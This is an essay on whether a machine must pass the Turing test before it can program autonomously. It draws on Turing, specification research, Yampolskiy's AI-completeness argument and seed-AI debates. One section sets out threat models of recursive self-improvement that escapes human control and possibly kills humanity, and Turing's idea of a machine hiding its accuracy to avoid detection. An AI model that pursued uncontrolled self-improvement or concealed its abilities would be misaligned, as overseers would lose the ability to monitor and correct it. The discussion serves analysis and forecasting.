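# Must an AI Pass the Turing Test Before It Can Program on Its Own?

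## The claim, the test, and what counts as autonomous programming

The Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. Autonomous programming means producing and maintaining working software from a goal, without a human writing the code, correcting it or specifying it in full. Some artificial intelligence researchers argue that no machine will program autonomously until it understands everyday language, and the background knowledge it relies on, as well as an ordinary adult does. A machine with that understanding would pass a demanding Turing test, so in their view a machine must be able to pass the test before it can program autonomously.

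The reasoning is that people ask for programs in ordinary words, which are ambiguous and leave much of what the asker wants unsaid. The statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made an early version of this argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He asked whether people could ever program a computer in "ordinary typed language" and thought they could if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible, because translation too would need a deep analysis of meaning. His argument concerns translation rather than conversation, but it has the same form. Opponents of the claim reply either that code is easier for a machine than conversation or that the Turing test measures the wrong thing. The argument has become less hypothetical now that language models have passed some versions of the test.

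### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a parlour game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, sends them typed questions, and then has to say which is the man. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, though the man can claim to be truthful too. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

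Read literally, Turing's description has the machine competing to pass for a woman. Later in the paper, Turing makes the other player a man, and the players' sex is no longer at issue. Seibel (1992) explains in *Turing Test, Etc* that the modern version leaves sex out and the judge just decides whether an unseen partner is a human or a machine. In the three-party form, which is closest to Turing's arrangement, the judge talks to a human and a machine and picks the human.

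The questions can be about almost anything. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. Turing may or may not have intended that error, but he argued later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

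The best-known number in the paper is a prediction. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance" of a right identification after five minutes. He was forecasting where the technology would stand around the year 2000, but people often treat the number as a pass mark, so that a machine passes once it fools 30 per cent of its judges. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so one who is right 70 per cent of the time can still tell the two apart to some degree. The closest thing to a standard in the paper is that the interrogator should err as often with the machine as with the man in the original game. Turing attached no figure to that comparison.

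How much a pass means depends heavily on who judges and for how long. Seibel describes a public contest at the Boston Computer Museum that restricted topics because no program of the day could have passed in open conversation. While recruiting judges, the organisers had applicants chat with ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turned people's own statements back at them. Over half the applicants thought it was human. In the contest itself, two judges mistook a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer. A test that certifies an adult's command of language must therefore be much stricter than five minutes with an average judge, and the claim makes sense only if it refers to that stricter test.

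Turing's paper also includes the idea of bringing a machine up to an adult's level. He reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write a program able to play the game, roughly a billion digits long, if they discarded none of their work. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the initial program would be short. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again, in a deliberate and faster version of evolution. Rewards and punishments would do part of the teaching, but they carry little information, so the teacher would also give orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving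 AI*, estimated that the schooling would take less than 1 per cent of the effort of writing the adult mind directly.

Turing did not make the imitation game a condition for programming. If anything, he expected machines to help with programming first. He wrote that a machine could help to make up its own programs and modify them after observing the results of its own behaviour, and he called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". He thought good play at the imitation game was half a century away. These predictions say little about autonomous programming, since adjusting a program based on its results is far short of building software from a goal. Turing said he did not know whether to begin a machine's education with something abstract like chess or by teaching it English, and that both should be tried.

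### Three jobs called programming

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for different kinds of work. Suppose a clinic wants a booking system.

A programmer might be asked to write a program that takes the opening hours, a list of one doctor's appointments with their start and end times, and a length in minutes, and returns the earliest start time at which a new appointment of that length fits within opening hours without overlapping another. An appointment may begin at the minute another ends, and if no time fits, the program returns "none". This is close to a formal specification, which has a single exact meaning. The programmer's job is to turn it into code, which doesn't require knowing what a doctor is. A second program can check the result against thousands of invented timetables. This kind of work can still be very difficult, because an exact statement of what a program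 must do may not show how to do it quickly, or at all.

More often the request looks like an email from the practice manager asking the programmer to let patients book online, keep some slots back for emergencies, and prevent double-booking. The programmer then has to work out what the manager means. A mother who books consecutive appointments for two children is presumably not double-booking, though both appointments may be under one phone number. Somebody has to decide how many slots to keep for emergencies and whether the clinic releases unused ones at midday. The manager hasn't mentioned that patients must not see one another's names, because any adult who has visited a doctor would know that. A task like this is underspecified, meaning that its description omits or leaves ambiguous something the programmer needs to know.

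Automatic programming was an early research field that aimed to turn informal requests into code. In *Automatic Programming Through Natural Language Dialogue*, Heidorn surveyed four projects that tried to build a system that could discuss a user's requirements in ordinary language and then write the program. Hall writes that the field had largely disappeared by 2007. He cites Lou Steinberg's explanation that once a specification is substantially simpler than the program it describes, understanding it takes arbitrary knowledge of the real world. The manager's email is this kind of specification, and it is short because the reader is expected to supply the rest.

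Someone also has to decide what to build. Perhaps the clinic's main problem is that one patient in eight misses their appointment, in which case text-message reminders would help more than online booking. Perhaps most of its patients are over seventy and prefer the telephone. Frederick Brooks argued in his essay *No Silver Bullet* that specifying, designing and testing the idea behind a piece of software is harder than expressing it in code. Tyner Blain's *Software Silver Bullet* (2006) quotes his remark that the hardest single part is "deciding precisely what to build". It also relays his suggestion that a business might buy a standard package and adapt its own habits to fit. That may well be the right advice for the clinic, but a programmer who waits for a specification would not give it.

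A machine that can only carry out exact specifications would not count as an autonomous programmer at the clinic, because a human would have done the specifying. A machine that could take the manager's email and deliver a system that worked, and kept working, would count, even though the manager chose the goal. Goals that are exact from the start but leave the code entirely open, such as "Make this program give the same answers in half the time," are harder to classify. This example involves no manager and no unspoken facts about mothers and children, and a computer can measure success. The language argument is strongest for the manager's email and for deciding what to build, and much weaker for a goal like this one.

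### What "must come first" could mean

Passing a Turing test could be a threshold for autonomous programming in at least three senses, and evidence for one may provide no support for another.

It could be a prerequisite, in the sense that nothing can program autonomously without the ability to pass. A single counterexample would refute this: a machine that builds and maintains software from a goal but cannot hold an adult conversation. A machine that converses perfectly and cannot program would leave it untouched, because a necessary condition need not be a sufficient one. (Good's "if and only if" asserted both directions, so either sort of machine would have told against his version, with translation in place of conversation.)

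The claim could instead be a prediction about which ability arrives first. Such a prediction can come true even if neither ability depends on the other. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and drove cars unaided across rough desert tracks in 2005. A forecast that chess would come first would have been correct, even though a computer doesn't need to play chess to drive. Similarly, machines might converse before they program simply because companies found more text to train them on, or more customers for chat.

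Passing the Turing test could instead be a useful indicator that autonomous programming is close. A prerequisite can fail to be a useful indicator. Every computer program now running needs electricity, but the arrival of mains electricity gave no indication of when machines would write software. Conversely, if one training method produces both fluent conversation and competent code, fluency is good evidence that competent code is near, even though neither ability depends on the other.

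The prerequisite reading also assumes both that programming depends on adult-level understanding of language and that a machine with that understanding would pass the test. But a machine might understand every word of the manager's email and still fail because it answers too fast, knows too much or makes no effort to seem human. Turing considered this difficulty when he asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called the objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. That answer works if the game is a way of recognising intelligence when it appears, but it does not justify inferring from a failure that the intelligence is missing.

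### Why the order matters

The order in which machines learn to program and to pass the Turing test matters beyond the history of technology because a machine that can program might be able to improve itself. I. J. Good raised this possibility in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that a good enough machine could be used to design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

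People usually cite the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

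Good's definition requires the machine to be superior at everything, and therefore at conversation. He also gave separate reasons for thinking that it would have to handle ordinary language with great ease. Its instructor could then teach it quickly, and it could later teach the instructor. This reason concerns speed and convenience, so it shows only that language would be very useful. Good added that natural language might well be an essential ingredient of scientific imagination. That would make language a real requirement, but he presented it only as very possible.

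Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, sets a lower bar, treating programming as the decisive ability. He argues that a computer about as good at programming as people are could program a slightly smarter copy of itself. That copy would be slightly better at producing the next one, and the process would run away like a nuclear chain reaction. The first gains might be small, since the machine would barely be capable of making any. Berglas expected the outcome to be fatal to humans because he could not see why such a machine would want them competing with it for resources.

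His argument assumes a good deal more than the ability to program. When he spells out the steps, the machine that understands and improves its own copy is "about as intelligent as man". The difference matters here because a machine with a human's general intelligence could presumably talk, while one with only a programmer's skill might not. The philosopher David Chalmers argued for a narrower version in 2010. According to *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), he held that an explosion requires only some capacity that can amplify itself and that correlates with other capacities people care about, not general intelligence as such.

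None of this establishes that the loop would run. Hall reports that attempts to build a system that learns and improves itself without limit had failed consistently for half a century, typically stalling at a disappointingly low level, and that sceptics called this hope the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall disagreed with them, mainly because the scientific community as a whole seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, illustrates how the loop can stall with a program that makes other programs faster and is applied to its own code. The first pass might yield a gain of 20 per cent and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. To keep improving, a system has to get better at finding improvements, not just run faster. Yampolskiy wrote that nobody knew the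 minimum intelligence this takes. He guessed at roughly the human level but did not rule out a lower one.

A system that can program on its own but can't pass the Turing test should worry anyone counting on a warning. Anybody can judge a conversation, but a program may rewrite its own code on one company's computers, where people outside the company can't see it. If adult conversation is a prerequisite, the public will meet machines that talk like adults before any machine can redesign itself, and will have at least a chance to react. If it isn't, the dangerous ability could arrive in a system that wouldn't fool anyone for a minute. Berglas proposed a ban on making faster computer chips, which he thought enforceable because chip factories need huge investment and large specialised teams. But the last step in software might take only a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world.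 The ban would have to be in force before they took that step, so it needs an early warning. Even if adult conversation must come first, it may not come early enough, because it could arrive ten years before self-improvement or in the same week.

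## The case that a programmer must first understand language and the world

In the 1970s a few researchers tried to build programs that could interpret requests like the clinic manager's email, so they had to work out, phrase by phrase, what people leave unsaid when they ask for software.

### What people leave out of a request

In *Informality in Program Specifications* (1977), Balzer, Goldman and Wile studied software specifications written in ordinary English. They found that these differed from formal specifications mainly in giving partial descriptions that a reader had to complete from context. In a companion paper, *Meta-Evaluation as a Tool for Program Understanding* (1977), they wrote that an informal specification omits much of what "the writer believes the reader can infer from the context".

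Their program, SAFE, was meant to make those inferences automatically. One test case came from the manual of a system that searched incoming messages for keywords and sent each message to the right offices. The description had nine statements, and SAFE needed to make about 61 decisions to turn it into a working program. One statement called for replacing all line feeds (characters that end a line) with spaces, without specifying where. Another required sending each message to every "assigned" office, though the description assigned offices to keywords as well as to messages. The writer didn't mention that the system should choose the offices before sending anything, presumably because it was too obvious.

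SAFE worked largely by trial and error. It listed the ways of completing a phrase, tried one, simulated the resulting program, and went back to try another if that program broke a rule that any sensible program obeys. *Imprecise Program Specification* (Balzer, 1975) shows how such a rule can settle a question in the same message-routing task. The writer said that the offices listed under a keyword should get the message if they had not already been assigned, but didn't say whether this meant assigned to the message or to the keyword. Because the offices came from the keyword's own list, they were already assigned to the keyword, and checking for that would be pointless. A reader can therefore work out that the writer meant the message without knowing anything about offices.

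SAFE got all but one of the 61 decisions right, but it had a lot of help, so its success is weaker evidence than it may seem against the idea that a programmer needs an adult's grasp of language. Its input sentences came with brackets marking their grammar. It also relied on a description of the things in the message system and how they relate, and Balzer and colleagues called building such descriptions arduous and error-prone. They warned readers not to assume that SAFE would cope with new examples of the same complexity.

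The system reduced each message to letters, digits and spaces before searching it for keywords. SAFE made sixty right decisions and one wrong one, which was to distribute this edited copy, without punctuation, instead of the original. Its designers attributed the mistake to SAFE's lack of any concept of what an object had been like before a change, which they expected to be able to add. But anyone who has received a memo would have caught the mistake, while no rule about sensible programs would have, because a program that sends out messages without punctuation runs perfectly well.

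Balzer had assumed that people are imprecise only where it doesn't matter or where one reading is obvious to them, so resolving the imprecision should nearly always take "only shallow reasoning". Someone who thinks language must come first can agree. The reasoning about the memo is very shallow, but it requires a fact that SAFE didn't have, and there are a great many such facts. Balzer himself reported a similar mistake. In the manual, the number of copies an office received was "a function of" whether the office had to act on the message or just know about it. His system interpreted this to mean that nothing else affected the number, but the writer had meant that other things might. Balzer thought people would discover the error only by watching the finished program run.

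Readers seem to resolve much of the ambiguity in a sentence without noticing it. *Prerequisites to Deriving Formal Specifications from Natural Language Requirements* (Weischedel, 1980) analysed 110 sentences from the English specification of a secure operating system for the US Department of Defense. Each sentence took about two hours to analyse and another hour for a second person to review, because people understand sentences mostly unconsciously and rarely notice the readings they reject. Words with several meanings caused little trouble. The hard problems included deciding which part of a sentence a phrase belongs to and inferring relationships that the writer hadn't stated. If the clinic manager asks for "a reminder to patients with appointments on Monday", Monday might be the day of the appointments or the day to send the reminder. A programmer who knows that people need some notice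 will rule out sending reminders on Monday for appointments that same morning, but must still decide whether the manager wants Monday reminders for appointments later in the week.

Lou Steinberg, in a private communication cited by Hall, holds that specifications much simpler than their programs generally depend on real-world knowledge in this way. That rule is too broad. "Sort these numbers from smallest to largest" is much simpler than a fast sorting program, but the missing details come from knowledge of programming. The rule works for requests that are short because they rely on knowledge of how people live, as many software requests do.

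### What the programmer has to know

Rich and Waters (1992) gave the fullest statement of the argument from missing knowledge in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*. In what they called the "cocktail party" description of automatic programming, a user who knows only about the job at hand writes a brief requirement, and a system that knows only about programming turns it into an efficient program. Rich and Waters considered this description a collection of myths, and they first attacked the idea that such a system needed no knowledge of the user's field.

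Rich and Waters asked readers to imagine a large company that needs a new accounting system. A manager with a rudimentary knowledge of accounting writes a short, vague request. An accounting expert turns it into a detailed requirement in accountants' terms, a systems analyst turns that into a specification in programmers' terms, and a programmer writes the code. The knowledge involved shifts gradually from accounting to programming, so somebody who knows nothing about programming never deals directly with somebody who knows nothing about accounting. Even the programmer needs to know a little accounting, or the system is unlikely to work. Rich and Waters concluded that you can describe something briefly only to a listener who knows "at least as much about the domain as you do".

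They argued that no request can ever be complete, however long. Their example is a cash machine where the customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and an amount, and takes the money. That description leaves out what every screen looks like, what the machine compares the password with, how the bank stops its own staff from stealing passwords, and what should happen if the line to the central computer fails halfway through a withdrawal. The bank will also want the code to be efficient, readable and cheap, and these aims conflict. In their view, there is "no practical limit" to what you would have to write down to make a hostile programmer do what you want. Requirements work because human programmers try in good faith to give people what they want, and a machine would have to make reasonable assumptions in the same spirit.

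The argument is strong, but it doesn't quite show that a programmer must pass the Turing test. In 1992, Rich and Waters thought it was already feasible to build a fully automatic program generator that dealt directly with users, if it stuck to one narrow field. It would need to know that field but could be hopeless at conversation. A system that served users in every field would have to be an expert in all of them, which they called superhuman. An ordinary adult, who probably couldn't explain how depreciation works, knows more than the narrow system needs to know and much less than the general one would need to know.

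Human programmers don't know every field they write software for, but they can use language to learn what they need. When a programmer gets a job at an accounting firm, she reads the manuals and asks the accountants questions until she knows enough. Her adult command of language, and the common sense behind it, allow her to learn accounting this year and hospital scheduling the next. Rich and Waters described programming as a continual dialogue, partly because users start with only a vague idea of what they want and partly because they want advice when their request turns out to be a bad one. A general-purpose autonomous programmer would need some way to take part in that dialogue, as people do through conversation.

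### A small problem, specified three times

An English description of a program can be ambiguous even when the task, unlike those in accounting and banking, involves almost no customs of its own. The smallest example in Rich and Waters is a program that reads a string of characters and returns the value of the octal (base eight) number in it, or −1 if there isn't one. Their two-sentence English description doesn't settle whether the number may have a minus sign. If it may, −1 could be either a correct answer or a report of failure.

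The best-known problem of this size was published by the computer scientist Peter Naur in 1969. Bertrand Meyer reproduces Naur's statement in *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (2018). The program takes a text of words separated by blanks or newline characters and arranges it in lines. It may break a line only where the text already has a blank or a newline, and "each line is filled as far as possible" without exceeding a maximum number of characters, called MAXPOS.

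Naur supplied a program and a proof that it met these requirements. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, who worked on software testing, later found seven errors in the program, some serious, according to Adrian Colyer's summary of Meyer's article *On formalism in specifications*. They partly blamed the problem statement. The table shows why, using a few short texts with MAXPOS set to ten. A slash marks a line break in the output.

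| Text | What Naur's rules leave open | One program's output | Another program's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good night" with two blanks between the words | Whether to keep the extra blank, which makes eleven characters | good night | good / night |
| "good night" with one blank | Whether the newline that ends a line counts towards the ten | good night | good / night |
| "good" and "night" on separate lines | Whether line breaks already in the text have to stay | good night | good / night |
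| "the unfortunately late train" | What to do with a word of thirteen letters | the / unfortunately / late train | the / unfortunat, then an error message |

A programmer could defend any of these programs by pointing to Naur's words, except in the last row, where no program can follow all his rules at once. It has to break the word, overrun the line or stop. Which is best depends on what the text is for. If a printer loses whatever runs past the edge of the paper, splitting a long word is better than losing the end of it. If the text is a list of passwords for people to copy, splitting one would be a serious mistake, because people could copy it wrongly.

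Goodenough and Gerhart replaced Naur's specification with one about four times as long. They took great care over it, even defining a word as "a nonempty sequence of nonbreak characters" in the opening, which the course notes for the University of Washington's *CSE503* reproduce. Meyer (1985) then checked their version for what he called the seven sins of the specifier and found six of them. The seven include silence, when no part of the text covers some feature of the problem, and ambiguity, when the text allows at least two readings of a feature.

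One of the ambiguities again concerns the long word. Goodenough and Gerhart wanted the output to correspond to the input up to the point of an error, but they didn't define that point. It could be the end of the last acceptable word, in which case the output for the late train is just "the", or the last acceptable letter, in which case the program also prints "unfortunat". Meyer also accused them of contradicting themselves by treating the input as a stream of characters in one place and as a sequence of words in another. A reader of Colyer's summary objected that they had written only that the input can be *viewed* as a sequence of words, which is consistent with its being a stream of characters. So readers looking for flaws in a specification may not agree on whether they have found one.

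Meyer translated the problem into mathematics and then back into English. The new version is about twice as long as Naur's and settles every row of the table. Each run of blanks and newlines becomes a single character, the newline doesn't count towards the ten, and the program uses as few newlines as it can. If a word is too long, the program prints the first ten letters and reports an error. According to Meyer, the mathematics reveals the difficulty with long words, because anyone who formalises the problem soon has to ask when it has a solution.

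Even so, Meyer's version isn't quite the same problem as Naur's. Take the text "I am very happy", again with ten characters to a line. Naur's rule about filling each line gives "I am very / happy". Meyer's conditions also allow "I am / very happy", since both outputs contain one newline and neither has a line that is too long. Meyer's version would also remove the paragraph breaks from a letter. People leave an empty line between paragraphs, which in the text is two newlines in a row, and Meyer's program would turn the pair into one blank or one newline. The specification is clear about this, but most people who write letters don't want it, and a programmer learns that by seeing letters.

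In *Specifications are necessarily informal* (1998), Le Charlier and Flener argue that a specification has to connect a formal program with its informal purpose. A formal specification is the most obvious way around the language problem, but somebody still has to judge whether it describes the right program.

The example shows that even careful writing needs a reader who can guess what people want. But the guesses here concern lines of text and require far less than an adult's full knowledge. Noticing a gap is also much easier than guessing what belongs in it. In its second test case, a program for scheduling a satellite channel, SAFE detected that the manual never explained how to calculate one of the required values. It couldn't supply the missing rule, but a programmer who notices a gap can ask. Asking "What should I do with words that are longer than the line?" takes some command of language,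 though far less than passing for a person does.

### From language to everything else

These examples connect programming with knowledge of the world, but the link to the Turing test also depends on the idea that fully understanding language takes everything else that human intelligence includes. Researchers therefore call language understanding "AI-complete". Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, traces the term to Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s and quotes its definition in the 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. A problem is AI-complete if solving it presupposes a machine with human-level intelligence, which makes it "just too hard". The glossary's examples are seeing and understanding and speaking a language as well as a human does. Attempts to solve these problems, which may look separate, had stalled because they seemed to need so much context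 and intelligence.

Pronouns show why people believed this about language. In "The receptionist phoned the patient because she had missed her appointment", "she" is the patient. If the sentence ends with "because she had found an earlier slot" instead, "she" is the receptionist. The grammar is the same in both, so readers have to rely on what they know about clinics. Other sentences depend on facts about weather, marriage or prices, and nobody can list all the necessary facts in advance.

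In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* (1992), edited by Stuart Shapiro, argued that understanding language requires encyclopedic knowledge and that "therefore, a complete Natural Language system will also be a complete Intelligent system". But understanding a request doesn't require the ability to carry it out. You can understand a request for a bridge that will carry a train without being able to design one, and a clinic manager can understand the request for a booking system better than anyone and still be unable to program it. Shapiro also gave problem solving, vision and reasoning from stored knowledge the same status as language. If he was right, a broad enough test of vision would be as good a threshold for general intelligence as a test of conversation.

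The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea more cautiously in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as a human adult would in all likelihood already have built one that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be very close to doing so. Adult-level language would therefore suggest that the ability to program was present or close. But a machine might still program well long before it understood language like an adult. To rule that out, one would have to show that any machine able to program well must also be able to converse like an adult.

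### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy tried to establish both directions with methods from the theory of computation. Computer scientists compare the difficulty of two problems by *reducing* one to the other. If a machine that solves problem B can also be made to solve problem A, and translating between them takes only polynomial time, then B is at least as hard as A, written A ≤ B. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem.

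He begins with an imaginary device called a human oracle, which takes in a string of characters and returns another. It can compute anything that any human mind can compute. He also describes a version that returns the average human answer. An AI problem is one that the human oracle can solve. A problem C is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and every AI problem h can be reduced to C (h ≤ C).

The Turing test, T, meets both conditions in his account. It is an AI problem because humans can pass it, more or less by definition. Any AI problem h has an input and an output, so a judge can type the input as a question and expect the output as the answer. A machine that can answer every question in the test can therefore solve h, which means h ≤ T. Chess fails the second condition because a starting position can hold only a limited amount of information, too little to encode most questions.

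Next Yampolskiy defines a problem called Programming, P. The input is a description of a program in natural language, and the output is source code that, once compiled, satisfies every requirement of the description, including unstated ones. His example is the student assignment "Write a program to play Tic-Tac-Toe." A student knows without being told that the program shouldn't take more than a minute per move, and Yampolskiy attributes this to common sense that comes from a shared culture.

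The last step reduces the Turing test to Programming. Suppose a machine can solve every instance of Programming, and the judge in a Turing test types a statement S. We ask the machine to write a program that responds to S as an average human would, attaching the conversation so far if necessary. We then run the program and send the judge its output. If we do this for every statement, the machine passes the test. So T ≤ P, and since h ≤ T for every AI problem h, h ≤ P as well.

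That makes programming AI-hard, meaning at least as hard as an AI-complete problem. Yampolskiy did not call it AI-complete because humans must be able to solve an AI-complete problem, and they may not be able to solve some programming assignments. An example at the time was "Write a program to pass Turing Test".

### What the proof covers

The chain begins with a much harder test than the one it ends with. For T to be AI-complete, the machine has to answer any question that *any* human could answer, including questions in research mathematics. But the assignment in the last step asks only for an average human's response. In Turing's game, a machine asked to prove a hard theorem could reply that it had no idea, as nearly everyone would. (Turing's own imagined player declines to write a sonnet, saying it never could write poetry.) The assignment could ask for the best human's answer instead,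 but the prerequisite view doesn't require that change. It needs only the last link, T ≤ P. I think that link holds, so a machine that could solve every instance of Programming would have the means to pass the Turing test.

The word "every" weakens this argument, because reductions of this kind concern complete solutions. A problem can be extremely hard in general while most of the cases people care about are manageable. For example, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through the towns on every possible list, but programs have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of towns. Likewise, a machine might build excellent booking systems, accounting packages and text formatters and fail only on assignments that amount to imitating a person. It would not have solved Programming, but it would still be very useful to a clinic that needed a booking system.

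No human has solved Programming either. Yampolskiy doesn't call it AI-complete because some of its instances may be beyond any human. Demanding that a program satisfy all the implicit requirements is also a problem. If Rich and Waters are right, these requirements are endless, and users often haven't decided on them. Human programmers do their jobs without meeting this standard, so a machine could presumably program autonomously without meeting it.

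Most of the conclusion also follows from the definition. Yampolskiy defines programming as starting from a description in natural language, and success as satisfying wishes that only somebody with common sense could infer. A machine that can do that for every possible description understands language by definition. If he had defined the input as a formal specification, the last step of the argument wouldn't work, because nobody has a formal specification of "respond as an average human would".

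Suppose that in the last step the judge types "Did you sleep well?" A program that responds to this one question need only print "Not really, the neighbours had a party." Any beginner could write that single line of code. All the difficulty lies in thinking of the reply, so the assignment is mainly a turn of conversation, and a machine can't complete it without being able to converse.

The machine could instead write one large program that handles any conversation, and use it for every statement. This would be difficult programming, but the machine wouldn't need to be good at conversation itself. People write chess programs that beat them easily, and engineers can build translation software for languages they don't speak. A machine might likewise know how to build a system that learns to talk from a large collection of text, yet be unable to hold a conversation. It would fail the Turing test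 if a judge questioned it directly, but once it had built the system, that system could take the test in its place.

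## The case that a machine can program before it can converse

People who expect machines to program before they converse think that code suits a computer much better than talk does. A machine can run a program thousands of times a second and record exactly what happens, but it can't test remarks on a clinic manager that way. Most of what the manager talks about, such as illness, money and other people's children, is also outside the computer.

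### A sense for code

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, made this case in the late 1990s. He wanted to build a *seed AI*, his term for an AI designed from the start to understand and improve its own code. In June 1999, a reader of a mailing list asked whether he would start it in a simple simulated space or give it vision and natural language from the beginning. In his reply, *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999), Yudkowsky agreed that an AI needs an environment to ground its thoughts. But he said that code was already an AI's native environment, and that it was richer than any environment people had seen.

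Yudkowsky (2000) explained the idea more fully the next year in *What is a codic cortex?* The brain's visual cortex turns signals from the eyes into edges, surfaces and shapes, and he proposed an equivalent for programs. A person reading a program that plays tic-tac-toe works out what each line does and how the lines fit together. Unless the program is very short, the reader loses track and starts reasoning about what the code ought to do instead of what it does. An AI with a codic cortex would take in the whole program at once, up to the limits of its working memory. If a line used a piece of data without first checking that it existed, the AI would notice the omission as directly as we see the edge of a knife. He suggested that one way to build such a sense was to run each line on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, and form a picture of the line from the results.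 The codic cortex would only perceive code, leaving the rest of the mind to write it.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) compared human programmers to blind painters who also lack a visual cortex and place one pixel at a time. He wrote that a machine with a sense for code might program better than people before it matched their general intelligence.

This claim is more modest than it sounds. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum, describes a seed AI as a program that would probably begin with minimal intelligence and rewrite itself up to the human level or beyond. But in the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky denied that seed AI was a way around the problem of general intelligence, and he spent most of the paper on the intelligence it would need first. Without that intelligence, he expected a self-improving program to remain an optimising compiler, a tool that makes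 code run faster without changing its method. He also suggested testing an AI that is still well below the human level by whether people talking to it recognise a mind at the other end. So his seed AI might well hold some sort of conversation before it programs well, but it wouldn't have to talk like an adult, which contradicts the view that adult-level conversation must come first.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagreed with Yudkowsky's view that an AI could program before it could converse. Goertzel's *RE: Seed AI* (2002) quotes an opponent, evidently Yudkowsky, who gives several reasons for expecting an AI to understand code long before language. Code is easy to experiment with, so the AI gains experience faster. Code also doesn't refer to an outside world that the AI has never seen. And when programming, the AI can find its own solutions and think in its own concepts, whereas a speaker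 of English has to use concepts people already have.

Goertzel answered that language takes broad knowledge but mostly simple thinking, while code takes complicated inferences, "which is why most people can't code". His example was a sentence saying that each man owns a dog for which all the girls have a special pet name. He wrote that people rarely say anything this complicated, but programmers deal with similar constructions all the time. He added that programmers learn much of their skill by reading other people's code and working with experienced colleagues, and that learning would be much slower without them.

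Most people can't code, but this is weak evidence about machines. Most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads either, and computers do it easily. The argument about learning from others is stronger, because it gives a reason for a machine to start with what humans have written. But even Goertzel used "language" to mean acceptable communication and decent understanding, including the ability to ask about unfamiliar subjects, rather than passing the Turing test. He expected an AI's conversation to seem alien until it was well past human level, since imitating another intelligence is harder than being intelligent in your own way.

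*Singularity and the codic cortex*, a blog post from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies, argues directly against the codic cortex. It grants that computers are much faster than people at the detailed bookkeeping in programming, but denies that this advantage extends to the hard part, which is inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program is about. It therefore considers programming as a whole AI-complete. The clinic's booking system supports the objection, since a machine that could see all the code at once still wouldn't know that patients mustn't see one another's names. But some programming jobs involve no subject matter outside the computer, and the objection is much weaker for those.

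### What an evaluator does

A machine can improve a program without talking to anyone if it has an evaluator, which is a program that automatically scores candidate programs. The machine tries changes and keeps the ones that raise the score. The case for programming first therefore doesn't depend on a codic cortex.

For example, one routine sorts three numbers in four steps. It compares the first pair, the second pair, the first pair again and the second pair again, swapping the two numbers whenever the larger comes first. The evaluator runs every candidate routine on the six possible orders of 1, 2 and 3. It rejects any candidate that gets one wrong and scores the rest by their number of steps, with fewer being better.

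| Proposed change | Steps left | Result on the six orders | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the second step | 3 | Turns 2 3 1 into 2 1 3 | Discard |
| Remove the fourth step | 3 | All correct | Keep, and start from here |
| Remove the third step as well | 2 | Turns 3 2 1 into 2 1 3 | Discard |

The machine has shortened the routine by a quarter. It could have chosen its deletions at random, and it has no information about why anyone would want sorted numbers. The loop then stalls, because two steps of this kind can't sort three numbers. To do better, the machine would have to change the steps themselves.

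Nobody had to write a new specification here either, because the original routine already gave the right answers and the evaluator could check each candidate against them. The same is true when the request is to make a program give the same answers in half the time, or when a machine tries to speed up its own code, which is why this kind of programming matters so much for self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected a young seed AI to start this way, improving small parts of itself against "simple and clear-cut performance metrics supplied by the programmers".

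Testing all six orders is enough to show whether a routine that only compares and swaps is correct. Most programs accept too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so a candidate can pass every test and still be wrong. Evaluators for larger programs therefore need carefully chosen tests or a proof.

### From AlphaDev to AlphaEvolve

In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev applied this kind of search to sorting routines in assembly code, the basic instructions a processor carries out. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* explains that earlier programs searching for fast code had relied on indirect measures of running time, whereas AlphaDev could optimise the time it measured on the processor. The work focused on very short lists because routines for sorting long lists repeatedly call the ones for short lists.

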